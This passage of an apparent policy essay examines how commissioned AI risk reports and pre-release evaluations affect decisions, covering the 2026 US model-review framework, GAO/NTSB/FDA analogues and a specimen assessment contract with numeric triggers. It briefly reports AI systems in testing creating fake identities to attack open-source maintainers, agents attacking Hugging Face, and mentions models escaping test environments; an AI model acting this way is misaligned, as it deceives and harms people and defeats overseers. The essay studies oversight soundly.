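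Companies can also be selective about what they emphasise. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra presented it as much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the announcement omitted less flattering independent findings that were in the system card. In simulations, Astra had created fake identities and tried to attack people who maintain free software. Socket sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress them, but anyone can check its claim against the card. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the card to warn that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable.

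Contracts can keep some findings from ever being published, including ones that would reflect well on outside assessors. Under sample terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, results from a non-public model are confidential, and an assessor needs written approval to publish them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the date the assessor wants to publish. The restriction ends once OpenAI releases the model, though the company still reviews what the assessor writes. If OpenAI cancels the model, the restriction stays.

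An assessor who persuaded OpenAI to cancel a release could therefore be unable to tell anyone. For example, if an outside group had warned OpenAI about GPT-6.1 Astra, terms like these would have kept its warning secret unless OpenAI agreed to publish it.

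## Capability forecasts and risk reports commissioned by governments

Governments also commission assessments of AI, often of capabilities that do not exist yet. A government that ignores a warning faces less legal risk than a developer that does the same. In the United States, for instance, people generally cannot sue the federal government over its policy choices. The risk to governments is mostly political, because after a disaster voters and opponents will ask what ministers knew and why they did so little.

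### Reasons to commission a report and not act on it

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood argues that officials often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Hood describes three kinds of strategy for avoiding blame: trying to shape how the public sees a problem, giving responsibility for it to somebody else, and choosing policies and procedures that leave little to officials' own judgement.

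A minister facing questions about AI and biological weapons, for example, can show concern by commissioning a report from an outside panel. The minister can then decline to comment until the panel finishes, by which time the press may have lost interest. If the panel recommends something unpopular, its chair takes much of the criticism. If the minister follows its advice and things go wrong, the minister can cite that advice as a defence.

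Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested part of this theory in *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), using British controversies from 1984 to 2003 that might have led to a public inquiry. Short-term blame avoidance helped explain when politicians appointed one. Follow-up on inquiries is often poor. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, counted 68 public inquiries between 1990 and 2017, which had cost at least £639 million. Parliamentary committees had fully checked the government's response to only six of them.

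Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) is more encouraging. Tama found that American national security commissions often did lead to reforms, particularly after a crisis and when they had a narrow mandate. AI forecasts usually lack both advantages because they cover a broad subject and concern a disaster that has not yet happened.

### Five commissions from request to decision

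| Commission | Question | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI, for the US State Department (2022–2024) | How can the government reduce the national security risks of advanced AI? | The risks are urgent and could, at worst, include human extinction | Congress did not pass the licensing system it proposed |
| UK Government Office for Science (2023) | What might AI look like in 2030? | Five scenarios, from disappointing AI to highly capable AI that is hard to control | Officials used them in preparing for a summit; no policy depended on which scenario came true |
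| International AI Safety Report (since 2023) | What does the science show about general-purpose AI and its risks? | Progress up to 2030 could stall, continue or speed up sharply | Governments discussed it at summits |
| California's expert working group (2024–2025) | What principles should guide rules for frontier AI? | The state should require more transparency and encourage outside evaluation | California enacted SB 53 |
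| US AI Futures Steering Committee (2026–2027) | How should the Defense Department prepare for much more capable AI? | Due by January 31, 2027 | |

The State Department reportedly paid Gladstone, a small consultancy, $250,000 for a report on AI risks. Gladstone's main proposals were a new agency, licences for developers and legal limits on the computing power used in training. The department lacked the power to enact these proposals. The report carried a notice that its views were not those of the department or the government. Gladstone finished it four months after President Joe Biden signed a major executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

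The British government also published its scenarios after an important decision, having committed £100 million to a taskforce on frontier AI about six months earlier. The scenarios may have helped officials think about what the taskforce should do, but they cannot explain its original budget.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began as a request from governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It makes no policy recommendations and states that it does not represent the views of the governments that support it. Such disclaimers let a government sponsor a warning without accepting it. They also let scientists from rival countries write more frankly, since no government has to defend every sentence. The drawback is that a government can praise the report without accepting or rejecting a specific proposal.

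California's report has the clearest link to a law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked a group of experts for advice, which looked like a standard way to delay. The group published its final report in June 2025. Legislators revised another bill, SB 53, to reflect the recommendations, and Newsom signed it just over three months after the report. His office said the law built on the report. Newsom might have signed a milder bill even without the report, and the experts' support gave him political cover. But the report reached a governor who could sign a law and legislators who already had a suitable bill.

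### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

The AI Futures Steering Committee began with the U.S. Congress' *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025. Congress included a similar committee in its annual defence act that December. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces the text. The committee must analyse how AI might develop over several time horizons, including routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks. It must also assess what America's adversaries might do with such systems and write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists.

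The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs run the committee, and its members include the department's chief financial officer. The people writing this forecast can therefore move money and staff, which Gladstone could not, but they will also be judging their own department's plans. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, though the committee can put other material in a classified annex.

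In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold warn that the committee could become a "box-checking exercise". Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget and required only quarterly meetings, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. As of June 30, 2026, no public document showed whether the department had met the April 1 deadline to set it up. The law did not require an announcement, so the committee may have been meeting privately.

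In a January 2026 Pentagon memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to update its purchasing rules so it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. A separate team has until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing the models the department uses, about eight months after the deadline for the purchasing rules.

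Congress has not said which forecast should change the department's plans, and the act does not require the department to respond to the committee's findings. Some legislators may not be waiting for those findings, since a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would create a separate initiative to prepare for AGI. The committee will continue until December 31, 2027, and Basumallik and colleagues argue that those last 11 months could matter more than the report if Congress keeps asking what the department has done with it.

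### The order of June 2, 2026

The Trump administration has also arranged to assess individual models before their release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have crossed it.

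Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they choose together with the government. The public might not get the model until later, although much of the press coverage described this as 30 days before public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days and that the White House dropped it after industry complaints.

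The order does not cite a risk report or a forecast. It also states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing, which Gladstone had recommended two years earlier.

A finding could still change what the government does. For example, if the NSA learned that a model could break into a common type of hospital software, officials could help hospitals fix the software before the model's release. But the order gives officials no power to stop the release. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by PPC Land (2026), expects the leading American developers to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules later. The developers also know that the government used export controls in June to force Anthropic to suspend two models. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

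### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials reviewed it on August 4 with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Semafor pointed out that uninvited companies might have to decide whether to join a scheme without seeing its terms.

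Sources described some of the terms that day in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. The framework covered only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." Excluding open models leaves a large gap, because researchers have reproduced some of the most worrying cyber abilities with models anyone can download, according to PPC Land.

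Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that even the companies in the room could not photograph the final document and were partly relying on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

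Secrecy makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Suppose a model goes through this review and then helps criminals shut down a power grid. The NSA might have missed the danger, or found it and failed to warn the developer. The developer might have ignored a warning, or officials might have decided that the model did not qualify for a full review. If the public cannot tell which of these happened, the review would protect both the government, which can blame the company for releasing the model, and the company, which can reply that the government had examined it.

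TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* (2026) reports the official argument for secrecy, that tests related to national security could contain classified information. This is a good reason to keep the tests themselves private. Publishing them could show attackers which weaknesses the government knows about and let developers train models to pass. Companies also need to know that officials won't leak their trade secrets.

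The case for hiding the review procedure is weaker than the case for hiding the tests. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the benchmarking but not the voluntary framework. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which isn't an argument that publication would cause harm. The government could publish who may take part, how long a review lasts and who receives the result without revealing the tests.

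On September 9, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts. But they argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules, and that sharing it only with the largest companies put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

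The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies on September 1 to obtain the government's AI testing framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing, without any oversight from Congress, which companies can release products. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but the AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found they revealed very little. The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

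Some oversight is possible without publication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, act as assessors. These centres don't depend on developers for money, but several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to criticise the NSA. Cleared congressional staff could provide another check.

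### Forecasts for developers

Developers have less often published forecasts they commissioned, but OpenAI described one in its March 2023 system card for GPT-4. The company worried that the launch might push rivals to rush and lower their safety standards, so it recruited expert forecasters to predict how different launch plans would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce the risk.

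This forecast was more useful than most commissioned ones because the forecasters compared options that OpenAI could choose. But the system card does not report that OpenAI delayed the launch in response. In response to the advice on publicity, OpenAI noted that quiet launches had not always worked, and it demonstrated GPT-4 on a livestream the day it came out. OpenAI had spent months on safety testing after training the model, so it was not simply rushing. Still, the forecast seems to have had little effect on the launch's timing or publicity, and OpenAI had not said beforehand how much extra risk would justify waiting.

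Anthropic's threshold for AI research comes closer to tying a decision to a forecast number, because an expected doubling of the pace of progress can be enough to cross it. But Anthropic itself produced the forecast behind its November announcement, and crossing the threshold did not require it to pause.

Nonprofits produce most of the large public forecasts. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, but the answers are 69 years apart, so an official who wants to wait can cite the later date.

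In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of virologists on a difficult test, and fell back to 0.4% if that capability was accompanied by safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

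Officials can use these figures to make decisions. An increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year, and the panel thought the two precautions could prevent most of them. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already reached it by April 2025.

### Why forecasts are easy to set aside

That mistake shows a danger of planning around a date. A government that had scheduled its precautions for 2030 would have started years late. If it had instead promised to act when a model passed the virology test, the experts' poor guess about timing would have mattered much less.

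Long horizons create another problem. If a precaution takes five years to build, today's minister funds it and a successor gets the benefit. Even the successor may get little credit, because nobody will know whether the disaster would have happened without the precaution.

Disagreement among forecasters is a stronger reason to wait when their estimates fall on both sides of the break-even probability. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss if a dangerous capability arrived within five years. It is worth funding if the chance of that arrival is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. If forecasters' estimates run from 5% to 40%, the programme is worth funding at every estimate. If it cost $10 billion, the break-even chance would be 20%, and the disagreement would affect the decision. A government that never works out its break-even point can cite uncertainty as a reason to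 wait in both cases.

Defenders of commissioned reports can reply that this test is too narrow. On Weiss's account of conceptual use, a report may change policy over many years by changing what officials think is possible. Someone who read the Gladstone report in 2024 might have understood a later warning more quickly, even if no law ever mentioned it.

Commissioned reports probably do influence policy, but the effect is hard to measure because a supporter can credit almost any later policy to an earlier report. The June 2026 order suggests that a different kind of evidence had more effect. Defense One and PPC Land connect the order to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that alarmed Washington in April by finding serious flaws in widely used software. After several years of general warnings, officials acted within two months of seeing what the model could do.

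Slow influence also requires people to read the reports and stay in government long enough to use them. A change of administration can remove many of those people at once, and legislators can't learn from a secret assessment they never see. Slow influence may also be too slow for AI, given how quickly the virologists' forecast went out of date. California's report, which has the best-documented influence of the five, affected a law within months.

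## Writing a commission whose findings can change the decision

American agencies act on some outside advice much more often than governments have acted on reports about future AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and committees of outside specialists vote on new drugs for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). None of these advisers can give an agency orders, so their records may suggest how to write a commission that a developer will act on.

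### Advisers that agencies often follow

By January 2026, federal agencies had carried out 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, according to Legis1. The rate varies by subject. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* puts it at about 84% for more than 4,000 recommendations on cybersecurity and "over half" for 484 on the COVID-19 pandemic. Counting partial action also raises the rate. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that Congress and agencies had fully addressed 72% of 2,148 recommendations on overlapping programmes, or about 77% including those partially addressed.

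The NTSB's record looks even better, but its success rate leaves out recommendations that are still open. In 2025, it closed 113 recommendations because the recipient had done enough and 12 because the recipient had not, a success rate of 90%, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. (Its *Safety Recommendations* page has 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88%.) At the end of 2025, the NTSB was still waiting for an acceptable response to 197 recommendations it had made to the Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation's agencies. Those bodies had satisfied it on only 36 during the year.

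Easy recommendations raise the success rate further. The NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator published one in March 2025, and the NTSB counted the recommendation as adopted, whether or not any company changed its practices. A bulletin counts as much as a new rule for every car, so an adviser who wants a high success rate can ask for bulletins. Harder recommendations do less well. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly 25% of the NTSB's recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration since 2000 had ended in unacceptable action, or in a new recommendation after another crash.

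FDA advisory committees are the closest parallel to an AI assessment because they vote before the agency decides. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) followed votes from 2010 to 2021. Within a year, the FDA had approved 127 of the 149 drugs that committees supported and 8 of the 66 they opposed, so it agreed with them in 86% of cases. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 55% of the time, because both were usually favourable.

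Agreement does not prove influence, since the FDA's staff study the same trials as the committee and might have reached the same decision alone. The agency also chooses when to ask for advice, and its rate of agreement will be higher if it doesn't ask when it expects a committee to disagree. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this research, notes that the FDA sought committees' advice less often over time and seldom called a committee back before approving a drug that the committee had opposed.

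Still, these arrangements have features worth copying. GAO follows up on its recommendations for years. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal, and the NTSB, not the recipient, judges whether the response is good enough. An FDA committee answers a set question while the drug is still off the market. Nobody has tested how much each feature contributes.

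### A specimen commission

Suppose a developer wants to release a model on April 5, 2027. Its commission might read as follows.

1. Decision. The company will decide by April 5, 2027 whether to release the model. Until then, it will use the model only for testing.
2. Question. Two assessors will each estimate the chance that the model, with its planned safeguards, is dangerous in any of the ways listed in an annex. They may add to the list.
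3. Trigger. If the average of their estimates is 1% or more, the company will add safeguards and ask for new estimates. If the latest average is 4.8% or more, or an assessor cannot make an estimate, the company will not release the model.
4. Selection and dismissal. A committee of independent directors will publish a list of at least four qualified assessors, draw two at random and set aside their full fees. Only the committee may dismiss an assessor, and it must publish its reasons.
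5. Access. From February 8, the assessors will have the final model, a version without safeguards, the company's own test results and interviews with staff they choose. If access is late, the decision moves back by the same number of days.
6. Publication. The assessors will publish their estimates and reasons by the decision date, or within 30 days if the company cancels the release. The company may remove only trade secrets and details that would help attackers, and the assessors may describe how much the missing evidence mattered.
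7. Response. Before it decides, the company will accept or reject each finding in writing, with its reasons, the action it will take and a deadline. The assessors will publish their opinion of each response.
8. Signature. The chief executive will sign the response and the decision.
9. Later check. By April 5, 2028, a different assessor will publish an account of whether the company kept its promises, for this model and its successors.

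The evidence for these clauses varies in strength, and a determined company could get round any of them.

| Clause | Evidence for it | Main cost | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | FDA committees vote before approval; some AI evaluators saw models too late to affect earlier choices | Less freedom to change the launch | Use the model widely inside the company and call it testing |
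| Question | METR found gaps in Anthropic's argument because it could criticise the question | A broader question takes longer | Offer too little time to study any added danger |
| Trigger | Mostly arithmetic; none of the five developers' frameworks described earlier has one like it | The company will hold back some safe models | Underestimate the harm, which raises the trigger |
| Selection and dismissal | The Gujarat experiment, though it changed several things at once | Few groups are qualified | List only lenient assessors |
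| Access | METR learned from private data that Anthropic's research had sped up more than its public report implied | Staff time and a risk of leaks | Coach the staff before interviews |
| Publication | METR's published disagreements with Anthropic | Rivals and plaintiffs may use the report | Call the most important evidence a trade secret |
| Response | The NTSB's practice; OpenAI's published answers to METR on gpt-oss | A written record for future lawsuits | Accept a finding "in principle" and set a distant deadline |
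| Signature | Indirect; courts care what senior managers knew | Personal exposure for the chief executive | Have lawyers write a statement that says very little |
| Later check | GAO's tracking | A second fee | Retire the model and say the promises went with it |

The committee in clause 4 still works for the company. A public body or an industry fund could draw up the list instead, if one existed.

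### Setting the trigger

The 4.8% is society's break-even point in the worked example, with its gain of 100 and loss of 2,000. The lower trigger of 1% is for adding the safeguard, which costs 20. If the safeguard removes all the danger, it is worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 20 ÷ 2,100, or about 1%. The table shows society's expected gain from a release, compared with zero for holding the model back.

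| Chance of danger | Release unchanged | Add a safeguard that removes all the danger | Add a safeguard that removes half the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58 | 80 | 59 |
| 5% | −5 | 80 | 28 |
| 20% | −320 | 80 | −130 |

At 2%, the company could release the model unchanged, but a good safeguard would make the release more valuable. At 5%, the company needs at least a partial safeguard. At 20%, a partial safeguard leaves a 10% chance of danger, so the company must hold the model back or find a better remedy. This is why the trigger requires new estimates after any change. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Opus 4 without results from Apollo Research on the finished version.

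Suppose one assessor estimates 2% and the other 20%. If the company has no reason to trust one more than the other, it should use the average, 11%. At 11%, releasing the model unchanged would lose 131, so the company should hold the release and try to find out why the assessors disagree. If no safeguard is available and another test could show which assessor is right, the test would be worth 29, because there is a 50% chance that it would support the 2% estimate and allow a release worth 58. The company should run the test unless its cost and the delay together come to more than 29.

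The commission has to fix the method of averaging in advance. Otherwise, the company can choose the method that gives the answer it wants. For estimates of 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, which blocks the release. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use to combine estimates, is about 3.2%, which allows the release with safeguards. Using the higher estimate would be simpler and safer, but one overcautious assessor could then block every model.

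The number is useful even though nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point, because assessors have to commit themselves and readers can see how close the decision was. A commission could add triggers that are easier to observe, such as the model escaping its test environment or helping novices complete a dangerous laboratory task.

### Gaming, delay and softened findings

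A company can most easily game the trigger by changing the numbers behind it. If it estimates the loss at 500 instead of 2,000, the break-even point rises to 17%, and a model with a 5% chance of danger passes. Someone who does not profit from the release should therefore estimate the loss, and the company should publish the figure before testing begins.

A company could also make small changes to a model and keep asking for new estimates until one is low enough. The test in the worked example misses 20% of dangerous models. If a company could run three independent tests and keep the best result, a dangerous model would have a 49% chance of passing at least once. The same assessors should therefore handle every retest and publish all their estimates.

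Delay can help either side. A company might hand over the model late, so that the assessors have to rush or take the blame for a missed launch. Clause 5 removes most of the benefit by moving the decision date. Assessors who dislike a model might also keep asking for more time. If each week of waiting subtracts 2 from the test's value of about 38, a six-week assessment still leaves about 26, but a 19-week assessment leaves almost nothing. The committee should be able to replace a slow assessor, but a missing report should never count as permission to release.

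Waiting can set developers back against their competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. CEO Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial", given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. No outside assessor forced Anthropic to wait, so this is evidence that a developer can tolerate a delay, but not that it would accept one on someone else's advice.

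The hardest problem is that giving findings more force may make them less honest. An assessor whose report is only advice can write "20%" without much trouble. If that figure would cancel a launch, the company will argue over every assumption, and the assessor may start to doubt a correct judgement. In Gujarat, where plants could be penalised for exceeding pollution limits, auditors falsely reported many plants as just under the limit.

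Small adjustments to the reported chance do little harm. If the true chance is 5% and the assessor reports 4.5%, society loses only 5 on average when the model is released unchanged. If the true chance is 20%, the same report and release lose society 320 on average. Anyone checking the assessors should look for evidence they ignored rather than argue over small differences in the estimate. It would help if each member of the team wrote down an estimate before discussing it with the others or the company, and if the later assessor could read those estimates.

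The company could also keep the trigger from the assessors until they submit their estimates, leaving it with a regulator or another outsider in the meantime. The assessors would then not know exactly how far to round down, though they could still guess. The public would also have to wait to see the trigger, so this works only if somebody outside the company can prove that it did not change.

### Power to stop a model

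An assessor is unlikely to sue a client that breaks these terms, and even if it sued, it might not get a court order in time. The developer could copy the clauses into the framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow, but a fine of up to $1 million for violating the framework would hardly deter a company with a valuable model to sell. A contract also doesn't make the developer bear the whole loss from a dangerous release. These are the main reasons for giving somebody outside the company the power to block a release.

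In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving that power to the government. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies or organisations they license would have to test frontier models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for this. The American government's order against Anthropic's models in June shows why, since officials never published a test that the company had failed.

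In *AI*, a commentary on the essay, Parekh (2026) calls this close to a licence to train. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different plan on the same day, under which developers would share limits on AI capability and raise them only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh points out that the plan includes no government role or means of enforcement. A developer that disagreed with an assessor could therefore carry on. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, would leave even more to the companies. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks sees fears about AI as "becoming a panic".

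The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan draft, comes close to writing the break-even rule into law. Licensed private organisations would assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk far enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The definition requires assessors to consider the probability and size of both, but gives no numbers. A developer could satisfy it with a generous estimate of the benefits, so the law or a regulator would need to specify who makes that estimate.

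Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the company's investors would benefit if regulation kept rivals out.

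The cost of an assessment is a serious part of this objection. A $5 million assessment would take a tenth of yearly revenue at a company earning $50 million, but only a thousandth at one earning $5 billion. The House draft exempts developers with revenue of $50 million or less. That protects small companies, but it would also exempt a well-funded start-up that had trained a dangerous model and not yet sold anything. Setting fees in proportion to revenue and requiring every developer above a computing threshold to take the tests would deal with both problems.

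Some of Amodei's proposals would hurt the leading developers more than their rivals. The most capable models would reach a danger threshold first, so their developers would be the first to wait while others caught up. Incumbents would gain an advantage later if a newcomer had to pass a test before selling a model no more dangerous than one already on sale. Regulators could avoid this by giving the older model the same test and withdrawing it if it failed.

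An agency can also be too cautious. Officials get blamed for a disaster they allowed, but few people notice the benefits lost when officials block a model. In the worked example, blocking a model with a 2% chance of danger would leave society 58 worse off. The FDA's record is somewhat reassuring, since the agency approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended. To keep AI officials from being too lenient or too cautious, a law could require them to publish their estimates of benefit and harm, decide by a fixed date and defend their reasons on appeal.

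Official approval could also become the best liability shield, because a developer could tell a court that the government had examined the model and approved it. Amodei writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough. If the law followed Amodei's advice, a developer would still have a reason to look for dangers after the agency approved the model, when millions of users may reveal faults that assessors missed.
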